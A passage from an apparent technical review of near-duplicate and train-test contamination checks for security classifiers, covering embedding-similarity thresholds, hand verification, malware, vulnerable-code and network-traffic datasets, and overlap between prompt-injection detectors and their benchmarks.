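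Both purities need a baseline. If Market 1 supplied 80% of the index, five random examples would give a source purity of 0.8 on average, so the auditor could learn nothing about the query from that score. The auditor should compare each purity with the make-up of the index or, better, of the examples that have the same label.

### Reading the pairs

The most similar pairs are easiest to find but least typical, so an auditor who reads only those will conclude that the test set is full of copies, even if it has just a few. A random sample of all the queries shows what a typical neighbour looks like. Some of the pairs should also come from below the threshold, where the missed copies are.

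It also helps to hide the similarity score from the person judging each pair. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, looked for people in a face-recognition test set who also appear in a training collection of about two million people. They showed their annotator each matched pair with three more pictures from each side, in random order and without the cosine similarity. The equivalent for malware would be to show the annotator two files with a few others from the same families and ask whether the two are versions of one program.

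### Where "close" begins

No single cosine similarity threshold identifies near-copies in every embedding space. *FineVision* (2025), an open collection of training images and text, treats two images as copies at 0.95 or above, whereas the *Nemotron* check examines texts further at 0.75 or above. The threshold also depends on the size of the index. The nearest neighbour is the closest of all the candidates, so its similarity tends to rise as the index grows, even if nothing in the index is related to the query.

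As a baseline, an auditor can take a few thousand training examples, find each one's nearest neighbour in the rest of the training set, and compare those similarities with the ones for the test samples. If the two distributions look the same, the test samples resemble the training set about as closely as training examples resemble each other, as a random split would produce. If the test samples lie further away, the test set contains newer material than a random split would give. If they lie closer, the auditor should find out how the test set was made.

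In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested whether benchmark images also occur among 1.85 million figures from medical papers. To set a similarity threshold, they took 5,000 of the figures, found the nearest other figure to each, and chose a value that only the closest 1% passed. The threshold was a cosine similarity of about 0.982 with one embedding model and 0.985 with another. The first model flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, and the second flagged 4.2%. Neither flagged any of the 2,000 paintings used as a control.

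They then looked at the 20 flagged images. At most one was a true copy. The others showed the same view of a different patient, such as two chest X-rays taken from the front. The paintings had been too easy a control, because nothing in a medical collection resembles them. A second set of radiology images was more informative. The two models flagged 4.9% and 0.9% of that set.

On security data, this way of setting a threshold can also miss most near-copies. If 30% of the training examples have a near-copy in the training set, a threshold set at the closest 1% will catch only a small share of them, probably the most exact ones. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping one embedding per person. They searched for 4,000 people with each person's own entry hidden, so every match should have been a stranger. They set their threshold at 0.5208, which only 0.1% of the best matches exceeded.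 Someone auditing a malware classifier could hide the query's whole family in the same way.

### Checking the threshold by hand

The threshold flagged 510 of the 3,567 people in the face benchmark, or 14.3%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one would expect about four false matches. Dai and colleagues divided the flagged people into six bands by similarity and checked 100 of them, with extra checks in the two lowest bands. They then weighted each band by its size:

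share of true matches = Σ (share confirmed in band × number flagged in band) / total number flagged

Suppose an audit flags 300 samples between 0.80 and 0.90 and 100 above 0.90. An auditor reads 50 pairs from each band and confirms 20% of the first band's pairs and 90% of the second's. Weighting these rates by band size gives an estimate of (0.20 × 300 + 0.90 × 100) / 400 = 37.5%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 55%.

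For the faces, an estimated 69.2% of matches were true, which implies about 157 false matches instead of four. Part of the difference may arise because the search used up to eight pictures of each test person and kept the best match, while the threshold was set using only one picture per person. Even eight chances would explain fewer than 30 false matches, though. Many others involved damaged training pictures, such as blank frames, that acted as hubs. The 69.2% also leaves out 42 of the 100 checks, where the training picture showed no usable face. If all of those were false matches, the share of true ones would be about 51%, and the overlap between the two datasets would be 7% instead of 9.9%. A threshold with a known error rate on one kind of query can therefore do much worse on another, so the auditor still has to inspect matched pairs.

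Auditors can also set the threshold directly from hand labels. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models already know the evidence needed to check a news claim. Two annotators labelled 180 claims, and the researchers tried every threshold from 0 to 1 to find the one that agreed best with the labels. The best threshold was about 0.6 for both embedding models, but it agreed with the labels on only 82.2% of claims for one model and 75.6% for the other.

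Because the results depend heavily on the threshold, an audit should report them at several thresholds. Readers who prefer a stricter definition of "close" can then see how it would affect the conclusion. In the face benchmark, 552 people had a match above 0.50, 322 above 0.60 and 148 above 0.70.

### Security texts that only look alike

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran into the threshold problem with security texts. Their *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes Cisco's chat model for security work. They checked whether public training datasets contained questions from the benchmarks they used, looking first for exact matches, then for questions that shared more than half of their tokens with a training text in runs of eight, and then for similar embeddings.

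At first they kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. Too many of these were false matches, so they raised the lower limit to 0.80. They also had a language model judge a subset of the pairs. These are the shares of benchmark questions, in per cent, that each check flagged:

| Training dataset and benchmark | Exact match | Shared runs | Similar embedding | Confirmed by the judge |
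|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca, CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 33.2 | 2.2 |
| Tülu 3, GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| Primus-Reasoning, CTIBench-RCM | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Primus-Reasoning, CTIBench-MCQA | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |

The embedding search flagged 140 of CyberMetric-500's 500 security questions as matching text in Tülu 3, and the judge confirmed three. One false match, for example, had a similarity just above 0.75. The benchmark question asks what security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with the operator "==", while the training text explains the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. They share a topic and some vocabulary, but they aren't the same question.

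Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest that security texts resemble one another by default, because they share technical terms and because embedding models were trained on too few of them to make fine distinctions. The shared terms surely matter, but the problem also occurs outside security. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the embedding search flagged 83% and the judge confirmed 4.4%. Any narrow subject can probably produce the same effect.

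The last two rows are a useful test because Primus-Reasoning was openly built from CTIBench questions. All the methods found the leak. But on CTIBench-RCM the judge confirmed fewer questions (74.9%) than exact matching had found (83.1%), so the embedding search and the judge together missed at least 8% of the benchmark's questions that appeared word for word in the training data. The upper similarity limit of 0.95 may be why, since the team excluded closer pairs on the grounds that exact matching would already catch them. In a classifier audit, the pairs above 0.95 are often the most important, and many will differ by a version number or a name, which exact matching would miss. It is safer to keep these pairs in a separate band.

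The 0.6% may also be too low, since the judge checked only a subset. Using a language model is still a sensible way to handle so much data. *TRACER* (2026), a method for finding leaked programming tasks, was applied to more than two million pairs. It labels pairs above an upper threshold as duplicates, drops those below a lower one, and sends only the uncertain pairs in between to a language model.

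The judge also needs checking. Spiesberger and colleagues compared theirs with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other. The share of duplicates rose steeply with similarity, from almost none among their least similar matches to between 60% and 85% above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 was therefore a fairly good sign of a duplicate with their embedding model and programming problems, but for the security questions most matches above 0.8 were false.

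### Scoring the two groups

Once the threshold is fixed, the auditor can compare the classifier with a simple baseline that gives each test sample the label of its nearest neighbour. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 test samples have a close neighbour in the training set and 300 do not.

| Group | Samples | Classifier correct | Nearest label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbour | 700 | 693 (99%) | 686 (98%) |
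| No close neighbour | 300 | 210 (70%) | 180 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 903 (90.3%) | 866 (86.6%) |

The classifier scores 90.3% overall, but 99% on samples with a close neighbour and 70% on the rest. On the 700 samples with a close neighbour, it gets only seven more right than copying the neighbour's label would, so they provide little evidence about whether it has learned anything beyond looking up similar cases. Of its 97 errors, 90 are on samples without a close neighbour. If only 20% of the inputs in real use had a close neighbour, and accuracy in each group stayed the same, the classifier would score 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.8%.

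The example doesn't show that the classifier memorised the 700 neighbours, because a sound general rule would get those samples right too. To find out, somebody would have to retrain the classifier without them.

The 70% accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 300 samples are malicious. If 70% of them are, a program that labels every sample malicious would do equally well, so the auditor should report the true-positive and false-positive rates in each group. With 300 independent samples, the 95% margin of error around 70% is about 5 percentage points, and it is wider if many of the samples come from the same few families.

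The simple baseline of copying labels from nearest neighbours also depends on the embedding. In the classifier's own last hidden layer, it is close to running the classifier again. With the neural malware detector that Prasad and Chawla tested, both were right about 96% of the time. For this comparison, the auditor should therefore use raw features or a separate encoder.

Studies in other fields have found both large and negligible differences between such groups. He and colleagues split their news claims into familiar and unfamiliar ones, based on whether a model could already produce the evidence, and checked that the two groups were similar in topic and style. All six models were less accurate on the unfamiliar claims, four of them by a statistically significant margin. The largest drop was from 74.6% to 63.7%. Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage on questions about the flagged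 medical images, which fits their finding that hardly any of the images were copies.

The size of the difference can also depend on how many false alarms the user tolerates. When Dai and colleagues removed the overlapping people from another face dataset, and then removed duplicate identities, the share of genuine matches the system missed rose from 0.46% to 1.65% at a false-match rate of one in 10,000. At one in a million it rose from 1.38% to 19.14%, while twenty random subsets of the same size stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%, so the smaller test set wasn't the cause. The system had learned to keep the people in its training data well apart, which made false matches among them rare and let the threshold for accepting a match drop too low. Something similar could happen to a malware detector if its benign test files have near-copies in the training set. The groups should therefore be compared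 at the false-positive rate the detector will have in use, with random groups of the same size as a control.

### Exact and approximate search

An exact search compares every query with every example in the index. For 100,000 test samples and a million training examples, that is 100 billion comparisons. With 128 numbers per embedding, the search takes about 13 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in minutes. Storing all the similarities at four bytes each would take 400 GB, but this is unnecessary. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes widely used software that handles queries in large batches and keeps only the *k* best results for each. The software can also return every example above a chosen similarity, which helps measure the size of a near-duplicate family.

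Embedding the data can take more compute than the search. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 GB of text with a large encoder. Using a classifier's own hidden layer takes much less compute, because it requires one ordinary run over the training set.

For much larger collections, an approximate index saves time by searching only part of the data. HNSW, a popular type, links each point to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Its quality is measured by recall, which in this context means the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that the search returns. The same setting can work well on one dataset and badly on another. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) reports an average recall of 94% on a collection of text passages and 69% on a collection of word embeddings.

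An index with high average recall can still perform badly on individual queries. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 with *k* at 100. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still fell below 0.99, so the search missed at least two of their 100 neighbours. That is a minor fault in most audits. But when the queries came from a different distribution than the tuning data, between 51% and 99.6% fell below the target. An audit is likely to include such queries, because new kinds of attack are the most important samples to get right.

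If the search misses a familiar sample's close neighbours, the audit will treat that sample as new. Suppose this happened to 30 samples in the invented example. They would be moved to the group of new samples, and because the classifier gets nearly all of them right, its accuracy on that group would appear to be about 73% instead of 70%. The audit would therefore understate the classifier's weakness on new samples.

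If the auditor recalculates the similarities from the original embeddings, the only error an approximate search can introduce is to miss a close neighbour. The samples it places in the "close" group therefore belong there, and only the others need an exact search. In the example, that means 330 queries instead of 1,000.

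## What have near-duplicate checks found in malware, vulnerable-code and network-traffic data?

Researchers have found many copies in malware, vulnerable-code and network-traffic data. Removing them from the test set usually lowers a classifier's score, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to about 60 points of F1. Most of these checks compared hashes or looked for inputs with identical features, and few used an embedding. The main exception is the Android study by Liu and colleagues, which looked for identical features for most of its classifiers and used embedding distance for one.

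### Android apps with identical features

Liu and colleagues repeated two comparisons of malware detectors, leaving out the test apps that matched a training app. The first comparison came from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, by Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023). Because malware changes over time, Chen and colleagues train a detector on one year of apps and then update it every month. They add the new apps it is least certain about to the training data, with their correct labels, and retrain it before testing on the next month's apps.

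Liu and colleagues used two datasets, APIGraph (apps from 2012 to 2018) and AndroZoo (2019 to 2021). Each app is a list of ones and zeros, with 1,159 features in APIGraph and 16,978 in AndroZoo. They counted a test app as a copy if its list was identical to that of an app already in the training data. The detectors had chosen different apps for labelling, so a test app could be a copy for one detector and new to another. To score all the detectors on the same apps, Liu and colleagues removed every app that was a copy for at least one of them. This removed about 10% to 40% of the test apps in APIGraph and 10% to 30% in AndroZoo, depending on the month. Splitting by date hadn't kept these copies out, even though they were all newer than the first year of training data and the monthly updates used only earlier months.

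These are the average F1 scores of the new method, in per cent, and its lead over the best older method in points:

| Dataset and labels per month | F1, all apps | F1, copies removed | Lead, all apps | Lead, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 50 | 89.39 | 86.08 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| APIGraph, 400 | 93.33 | 88.67 | 4.11 | 3.27 |
| AndroZoo, 50 | 79.29 | 56.83 | 15.87 | 2.55 |
| AndroZoo, 400 | 84.23 | 73.73 | 7.41 | 4.18 |

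The new method still ranked first, but on AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, its lead in balanced accuracy shrank from 9.37 points to 0.86. Its balanced accuracy fell from 84.84% to 71.94%, and the share of malware it missed rose from 29.79% to 55.65%. A change in the ratio of malicious to benign apps can't explain the decline, because balanced accuracy fell too.

APIGraph had at least as many copies as AndroZoo, but its scores fell much less. The share of copies in a test set is therefore a poor guide to how much they raise the score, because the increase also depends on how hard the remaining apps are to classify.

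The new method may have lost part of its lead because of how it selects apps. If it tends to pick apps from large near-duplicate families, one new label will help the detector classify many later copies. That would save analysts work, but it wouldn't make the detector better at recognising new malware. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### A ranking that reversed

The second comparison was Liu and colleagues' own. They collected Google Play apps released between January 2018 and December 2021 and used them to compare a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with a graph neural network. The random forest used 2,970 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The graph neural network used a graph showing which system calls in an app can follow which others. Each of the eight test sets had 8,000 apps, 480 of them malicious, and was newer than its training data.

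For the random forest, a copy was again an app with identical features. For the graph network, they compared embeddings instead, because no fast method is known for checking whether two large program graphs are the same. A test app counted as a copy if its cosine similarity to a training app reached a threshold very close to 1, such as 0.9998. They then removed every app that met either definition, which shrank each test set by between 53% and 76%.

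The random forest had the higher F1 on all eight full test sets. With the copies removed, the graph network had the higher F1 on seven of the eight. On the sixth test set, for example, the random forest's F1 fell from 85.88 to 25.14, while the graph network's fell from 71.81 to 66.14. Liu and colleagues conclude that the random forest is better at memorising and the graph network at generalising. The graph network also did better when they looked up the labels of copies and used each model only for the other apps.

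How solid is the reversal? The published error rates imply these counts for the apps that remained:

| Test set | Malicious apps left | Caught by random forest | Caught by graph network | FPR, random forest | FPR, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 25 | 55 | 0.03% | 2.18% |
| 2 | 82 | 25 | 35 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 90 | 28 | 32 | 0.44% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 109 | 53 | 63 | 0.00% | 0.40% |
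| 5 | 131 | 46 | 79 | 0.61% | 0.72% |
| 6 | 146 | 22 | 83 | 0.21% | 0.66% |
| 7 | 374 | 312 | 303 | 0.25% | 1.45% |
| 8 | 93 | 14 | 42 | 0.15% | 0.49% |

Some of the graph network's gains are small. In the third test set, it caught only four more malicious apps than the random forest. In the first, it caught 30 more but raised about 70 false alarms, compared with one for the random forest. The random forest might also have caught more with a lower threshold for flagging apps. The fifth test set gives the fairest comparison because the two false-positive rates are close. There, the graph network caught 79 malicious apps and the random forest caught 46, so different thresholds can't explain the whole reversal.

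The random forest's one win, on the seventh of the eight test sets, also matters more than the count of wins suggests, because that set held a third of all the remaining malicious apps. Both models caught more than 80% of the malicious apps in that set.

### Was the removal fair to both models?

Liu and colleagues set the embedding threshold separately for each test set. They tried a range of values and kept the one that made the two sets of copies overlap most, measured as

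overlap = number of apps in both sets / number of apps in at least one

The embedding search therefore can't serve as independent confirmation of the feature-based search, because they tuned one to match the other.

Even so, the two definitions disagreed about many of the removed apps, which counted as copies for only one of the two models. In the first test set, 3,245 apps had identical features to a training app, 4,141 passed the embedding threshold, and 4,694 met at least one definition. So 3,245 + 4,141 − 4,694 = 2,692 apps met both, or 57% of the 4,694. Across the eight test sets, this share ranged from 23% to 62%.

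In total, the procedure removed about 14,200 apps from the test sets only because of their embeddings, and about 6,500 only because of their features. The first group resembled training apps in the graph network's embeddings but not in the random forest's features, so removing it should have lowered the graph network's performance more, yet the graph network still won. But the result depends mostly on a few hundred malicious apps, and the published counts don't separate those by type of match. Training also pulls apps with the same label together in the graph network's embedding space, so some apps with similarity above 0.9998 may not have been copies.

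A simple check would be to score both models on the apps without identical features, and then again on the apps without a close embedding. If the graph network scored higher both times, combining the two criteria in the main comparison wouldn't matter. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence that copies can change which model looks better, and weaker evidence that graph networks generalise better than random forests.

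### Why different apps can match

Liu and colleagues take the matches as a strong sign that the app files have a lot in common. Similar files can still serve quite different purposes. For example, a restaurant's menu app and a fake prize draw made with the same online app builder could request the same permissions and make the same system calls.

Two such apps could have matching features but opposite labels. A classifier that sees only the features must give both apps the same score, so it would get one wrong however well it was trained. An auditor who finds such a pair should check the labels first. If both labels are right, the features leave out whatever makes one app malicious.

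Opposite labels may explain why the random forest's F1 on the seventh test set rose from 75.90 to 89.91 when the copies were removed. Removing them eliminated 220 of its 228 false alarms, all on benign apps that matched a training app. Many of those training apps may have been labelled malicious, but the published figures don't include the labels needed to confirm this. The rise in F1 does show that copies can lower a score as well as raise it.

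Copies also become rarer as the training data age. With the first training set held fixed, the share of test apps whose features were identical to those of a training app fell from 40.6% in the first test set to 3.2% in the eighth. When the training data moved forward in time with the test set, the share stayed between 27% and 54%. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time between training and testing.

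### Malware turned into images

Some researchers convert the bytes of a program into the pixels of a greyscale image and use an image classifier to identify its malware family. Larson and Leach trace the idea to 2011, when Nataraj and colleagues reported 98.08% accuracy on 25 families by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Papers on later benchmarks usually report accuracies between 97% and 99%.

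In October 2026, Larson and Leach published an audit of ten such benchmarks. They found exact copies by hashing the pixels, and near-copies with a perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking images similar 64-bit codes. Two images counted as near-copies if their codes differed in at most four bits. Neither method uses a trained embedding. Larson and Leach then trained ResNet-50, an image network, once on an ordinary random split and once on a split that kept only one image from each group of copies.

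| Benchmark | Test images with an identical training image | Identical or nearly identical | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 14.6% | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Dumpware10 | 0% | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| MaleVis | 5.1% | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 14.9% | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| AndroDex | 32.3% | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

For MaleVis, MalNet-Tiny and Dumpware10, the overlap figures describe each benchmark's own published split. Accuracy also fell by 5.3 points on Virus-MNIST and 10.5 on MOTIF, for which there are no comparable overlap figures. The drops on Malimg and Dumpware10 were too small to distinguish from chance. On AndroDex, the drop was clear for ResNet-50 but not for two other networks, which had fewer training runs.

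Larson and Leach write that accuracy fell on the benchmarks where they had found substantial leakage. Malimg is an exception, because a third of its test images had a near-copy in the training set but its accuracy hardly changed. The images without copies are probably just as easy to classify. A tree ensemble that saw only 32 × 32 thumbnails scored 98.4% on the random split. Malimg and APIGraph both show that high overlap doesn't always inflate the score.

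They also compared the same trained network's accuracy on test images with and without a near-copy. Because the images with near-copies might belong to easier families, they reweighted the results to give both groups the same mix of families. Accuracy on the images without near-copies was then 21 points lower on MalNet-Tiny and 33 points lower on MOTIF.

Removing copies makes the training set smaller, which could lower accuracy by itself. To rule this out, Larson and Leach put copies of training images back into the training set but kept out all copies of test images. Accuracy on MaleVis rose only from 90.25% to 90.64%, far below the 96.4% on the random split. Results were similar on the other four benchmarks where accuracy had fallen. The network's higher accuracy on the random split therefore came from test images with a copy in the training set.

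The drop was larger when the definition of a copy was looser. On MaleVis, it was 3.7 points when only images with identical perceptual hashes counted as copies, 6.1 points when the hashes could differ by up to four bits, and 7.3 points when they could differ by up to eight.

### The same files as features and as images

Larson and Leach compared two representations of the same Windows programs from the MOTIF dataset. With EMBER's list of features, 2.2% of the programs had a near-copy, and removing copies didn't lower accuracy. With the programs represented as images, 19.7% had a near-copy. Shared headers, padding and packer code can make different programs look alike. The classifier that used EMBER's features was also more accurate, at 73.9% compared with 63.6% for the image network.

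An auditor should therefore search for copies in the form that the classifier receives. *On the impact of sample duplication in machine-learning-based Android malware detection* (2021), which Larson and Leach cite, also found that removing copies from lists of features left the accuracy of supervised classifiers largely unchanged. That makes the large drops in the Android study more surprising, but both results can be right because the effect of removing copies depends on the dataset and on how hard the remaining samples are to classify, as the difference between APIGraph and AndroZoo shows.

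Splitting by date reduced near-copies between training and test sets more on MOTIF than on the Android data. When Larson and Leach trained on programs that appeared up to January 2020 and tested on later ones, 2.3% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, compared with about 18% in random splits. Accuracy fell from 45.4% to 20.6%, though some of that drop must come from the newer malware being harder to recognise. The test set also had only 299 programs.

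Identical images can also have opposite labels. MaleX contains more than a million Windows programs, with no duplicate files, but 17,317 of its images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and benign programs. These groups limit the accuracy of any classifier that uses only the images.

Mitu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, still relied on file hashes to keep each file on one side of the split and didn't look for near-copies. The network classified images into 14 classes with more than 99% accuracy, even when the images were shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. A decision tree that used only four pixels reached 84.5%. Files in a class must have very similar layouts for this to work. A search for near-copies would help show whether the layouts are similar because the files are versions of one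 program or because the families have a recognisable structure.

### Copied functions in vulnerability datasets

A vulnerability detector reads source code, usually one function at a time, and labels it vulnerable or safe. Much of its training data comes from security fixes in open-source projects, with the function before the fix labelled "vulnerable" and the corrected version labelled "safe". According to Larson and Leach, Allamanis showed in 2019 that duplicated code inflates the measured performance of models trained on code. Since then, creators of vulnerability datasets have removed copies mainly with hashes, and they have had to correct the procedure several times.

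One problem is that changing a single space gives a function a new hash, so the old and new versions look like different functions. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports that 4% of its labels were wrong because its creators had treated functions in which only the spacing changed as security fixes. In a combination of three older datasets, the figure was 6%.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) addressed this a year later with the PrimeVul dataset, which was built by merging functions from four datasets, deleting all spaces, tabs and line breaks, and comparing MD5 hashes to find duplicates. The paper states that no vulnerable function can now leak from the training set to the test set. That is true of exact copies and copies that differ only in whitespace, but renaming one variable changes the hash, so the function counts as new.

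*Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, explains how copies of a function can also have opposite labels. If developers fix a function twice, the version between the fixes is the corrected version in the first fix and the faulty version in the second. It therefore enters the dataset once as safe and once as vulnerable, and a detector can't get both right even though both labels follow the collection rule.

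The same function also often appears in several datasets. *VulScribeR* (2024), which generates extra training examples for vulnerability detectors, used hashes to remove any PrimeVul function that also occurred in Devign, an older dataset. Otherwise, a test on a second dataset may include functions that the detector was trained on. *R+R* (2025), a study of data for models that repair vulnerabilities, searched for exact copies within and between the training, validation and test sets. It first deleted the weakness-type tag at the start of each input, because copies of a function with different tags would not match.

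*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) used PrimeVul to compare detectors that look up similar known examples before they classify a function. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, and its creators split it by date. The comparison used a subset of 5,480 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its corrected version.

The two versions in each pair may differ by only one line, so a general-purpose encoder will probably place them very close together despite their opposite labels. An auditor who deleted all close pairs would delete the hardest part of the benchmark. It would be better to keep both versions of a function on the same side of the split and search only for matches between different fixes.

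These checks are good evidence that vulnerability datasets contain copies, but they don't measure how much the copies raise a detector's score. Liu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the PrimeVul paper counted the copies in earlier datasets but didn't test the effect of those copies alone.

### Network traffic that repeats itself

A flow is the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Encryption hides the content, so classifiers often use the size, direction and timing of the packets. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) looked for flows with identical values in 12 datasets. In more than half of the datasets, over 50% of the flows were redundant. Flows often repeat because many users' machines send the same requests to the same services and because scripts run on a schedule.

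They then tested a simple classifier that finds the most similar training flows and copies their label. It compares up to the first 30 packets by adding up the differences in size, direction and timing, with no trained embedding. These are its results on four datasets of attacks and malicious traffic, in per cent:

| Dataset | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Best published accuracy | Highest accuracy possible |
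|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.31 | 98.85 | 99.17 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.84 | 99.93 | 99.97 |
| EdgeIIoTset | 99.82 | 99.97 | 99.85 |
| CIC-DoHBrw | 98.66 | 99.81 | 98.79 |

The last column allows for identical flows with different labels. A classifier has to give them all the same label, so the best it can do is to choose the most common one:

highest accuracy = (flows without conflicting labels + flows with the most common label in each conflicting group) / all flows

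For example, if ten identical flows include seven attacks and three benign connections, a classifier can get at most seven of them right. The limit applies only to classifiers that use this packet information. The best published results on EdgeIIoTset and CIC-DoHBrw exceed this limit, presumably because those methods used other features or prepared the data differently.

Across the study's 15 tasks, the nearest-neighbour classifier did better on datasets with more copies (rank correlation 0.74). The correlation doesn't prove that the copies caused the high scores, but a different split of CIC-DoHBrw also suggests that they did. This dataset contains encrypted look-ups of web addresses, some made by malicious tools. The classifier scored 98.66% with a random split, but 79.61% when Jerabek and colleagues put different servers in the training and test sets, even though the highest possible accuracy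 hardly changed.

### How bad are the conflicting labels?

Jerabek and colleagues also found that 60.3% of the malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 and 52.4% of those in CIC-IDS-2017 were identical to a benign flow. They suspect errors in the labels, and they estimate that a detector's false-positive rate can't be lower than 2.65% on UNSW-NB15 and 9.12% on CIC-IDS-2017.

Jerabek and colleagues calculated the 9.12% false-positive rate and the highest possible accuracy of 99.97% under different assumptions. For the false-positive rate, they assumed that a detector flags a whole group of identical flows if even one of them is malicious. For the accuracy, they gave each group its most common label. The figures don't describe the same classifier, because one that is wrong on only 0.03% of flows couldn't raise false alarms on 9% of the benign ones.

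So the 9.12% false-alarm figure applies only if a detector must catch every attack. If both figures describe the same kind of flows, a detector could avoid nearly all those false alarms by missing about 0.14% of the malicious flows (0.03% of all flows, given that 20.89% of all flows are malicious). Most of the conflict would then come from large groups in which a few flows are labelled differently from the rest. An auditor who finds identical inputs with opposite labels should therefore count how many examples have each label, since a group with 1,000 benign flows and one attack is a very different problem from an even split.

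### Packets from one connection on both sides of the split

Some traffic classifiers label single packets instead of whole flows. If their developers assign packets to the training and test sets at random, packets from the same connection will end up in both. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) examined eight earlier models that turn traffic into embeddings. Four used data split by packet, three used data split by flow, and the method for the other was unclear. Papers on such models report accuracy of up to 98%.

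Zhao and colleagues tested some of these models on encrypted traffic from 120 websites, keeping all packets of a flow on the same side of the split. Accuracy barely reached 40%. When they froze the part of each model that computes the embeddings and trained only the final classifier, accuracy dropped below 30%, which suggests that the embeddings contained little useful information about the traffic. A simple classifier without any such embedding did better than all the models, including one that Zhao and colleagues had designed.

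This leak follows from how the developers split the data, and it wasn't found by searching for similar packets. Comparing hashes of whole packets would probably not reveal it, because two packets from one connection have different encrypted content. But they share information about the connection, which a model can use to recognise it. An auditor should therefore record which connection each packet in the index belongs to, and check whether a test packet's nearest neighbours come from its own connection.

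The index should also include the pretraining data. Two of the eight models, YaTC and NetMamba, were pretrained on the same datasets later used to test them. Splitting the labelled data correctly doesn't remove this overlap.

Later work has adopted the stricter split. *ProtoTab* (2026), which introduces a method for classifying encrypted traffic, keeps whole flows together and cites accuracy drops of more than 20 points in earlier models once researchers controlled for such leaks and for fields that identify the connection. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used the same split but still found that classifiers relied on traces of how the traffic was recorded, such as TCP timestamps and incorrect checksums. Classifiers can do this even when no flow appears twice, so a search for copies alone wouldn't reveal it.

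## How much do prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors overlap with their benchmarks?

Published checks have found overlaps ranging from zero to 85% of a benchmark's attacks, depending on the dataset and on what counts as a match. Outsiders can't check most detectors because the training data are private. Liu evaluated fifteen detectors in October 2026, and only two had enough public information for an audit. The checks also show that copied attack text, the easiest overlap to search for, can be a poor predictor of a detector's performance.

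### Shared words and similar meanings

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, published in May 2026, trains a small classifier on the hidden states of a guard model, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It tests this classifier on datasets left out of training. The test is fair only if those datasets differ from the training datasets, so the paper first measured how much they overlapped.

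It compared each attack dataset with the other attack datasets, and each benign dataset with the other benign ones. Two of its measures count the prompts that share at least one run of 7 or 13 consecutive words (a 7-gram or 13-gram) with the other datasets. The other two use the MPNet encoder and count the prompts whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 or 0.85. The paper treats 0.85 as a strong paraphrase and 0.70 as a looser overlap in topic. These are the shares of matching prompts in the pool for direct attacks, in per cent:

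| Dataset | Class | 7-gram | 13-gram | Cosine ≥ 0.70 | Cosine ≥ 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | Attack | 4.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| BeaverTails | Attack | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| OR-Bench-Toxic | Attack | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Attack | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mosscap | Attack | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Yanismiraoui | Attack | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
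| SoftAge | Benign | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10k_prompts | Benign | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 0.27 |
| Dolly | Benign | 0.47 | 0.07 | 3.33 | 0.87 |
| Enron | Benign | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

AART has the most 7-gram matches but almost no close neighbours. Dolly has the most close neighbours (3.33% of its prompts) but few 7-gram matches (0.47%), so at least 2.86% of its prompts have a neighbour with a similarity of 0.70 or above without sharing any run of seven words with the other benign datasets.

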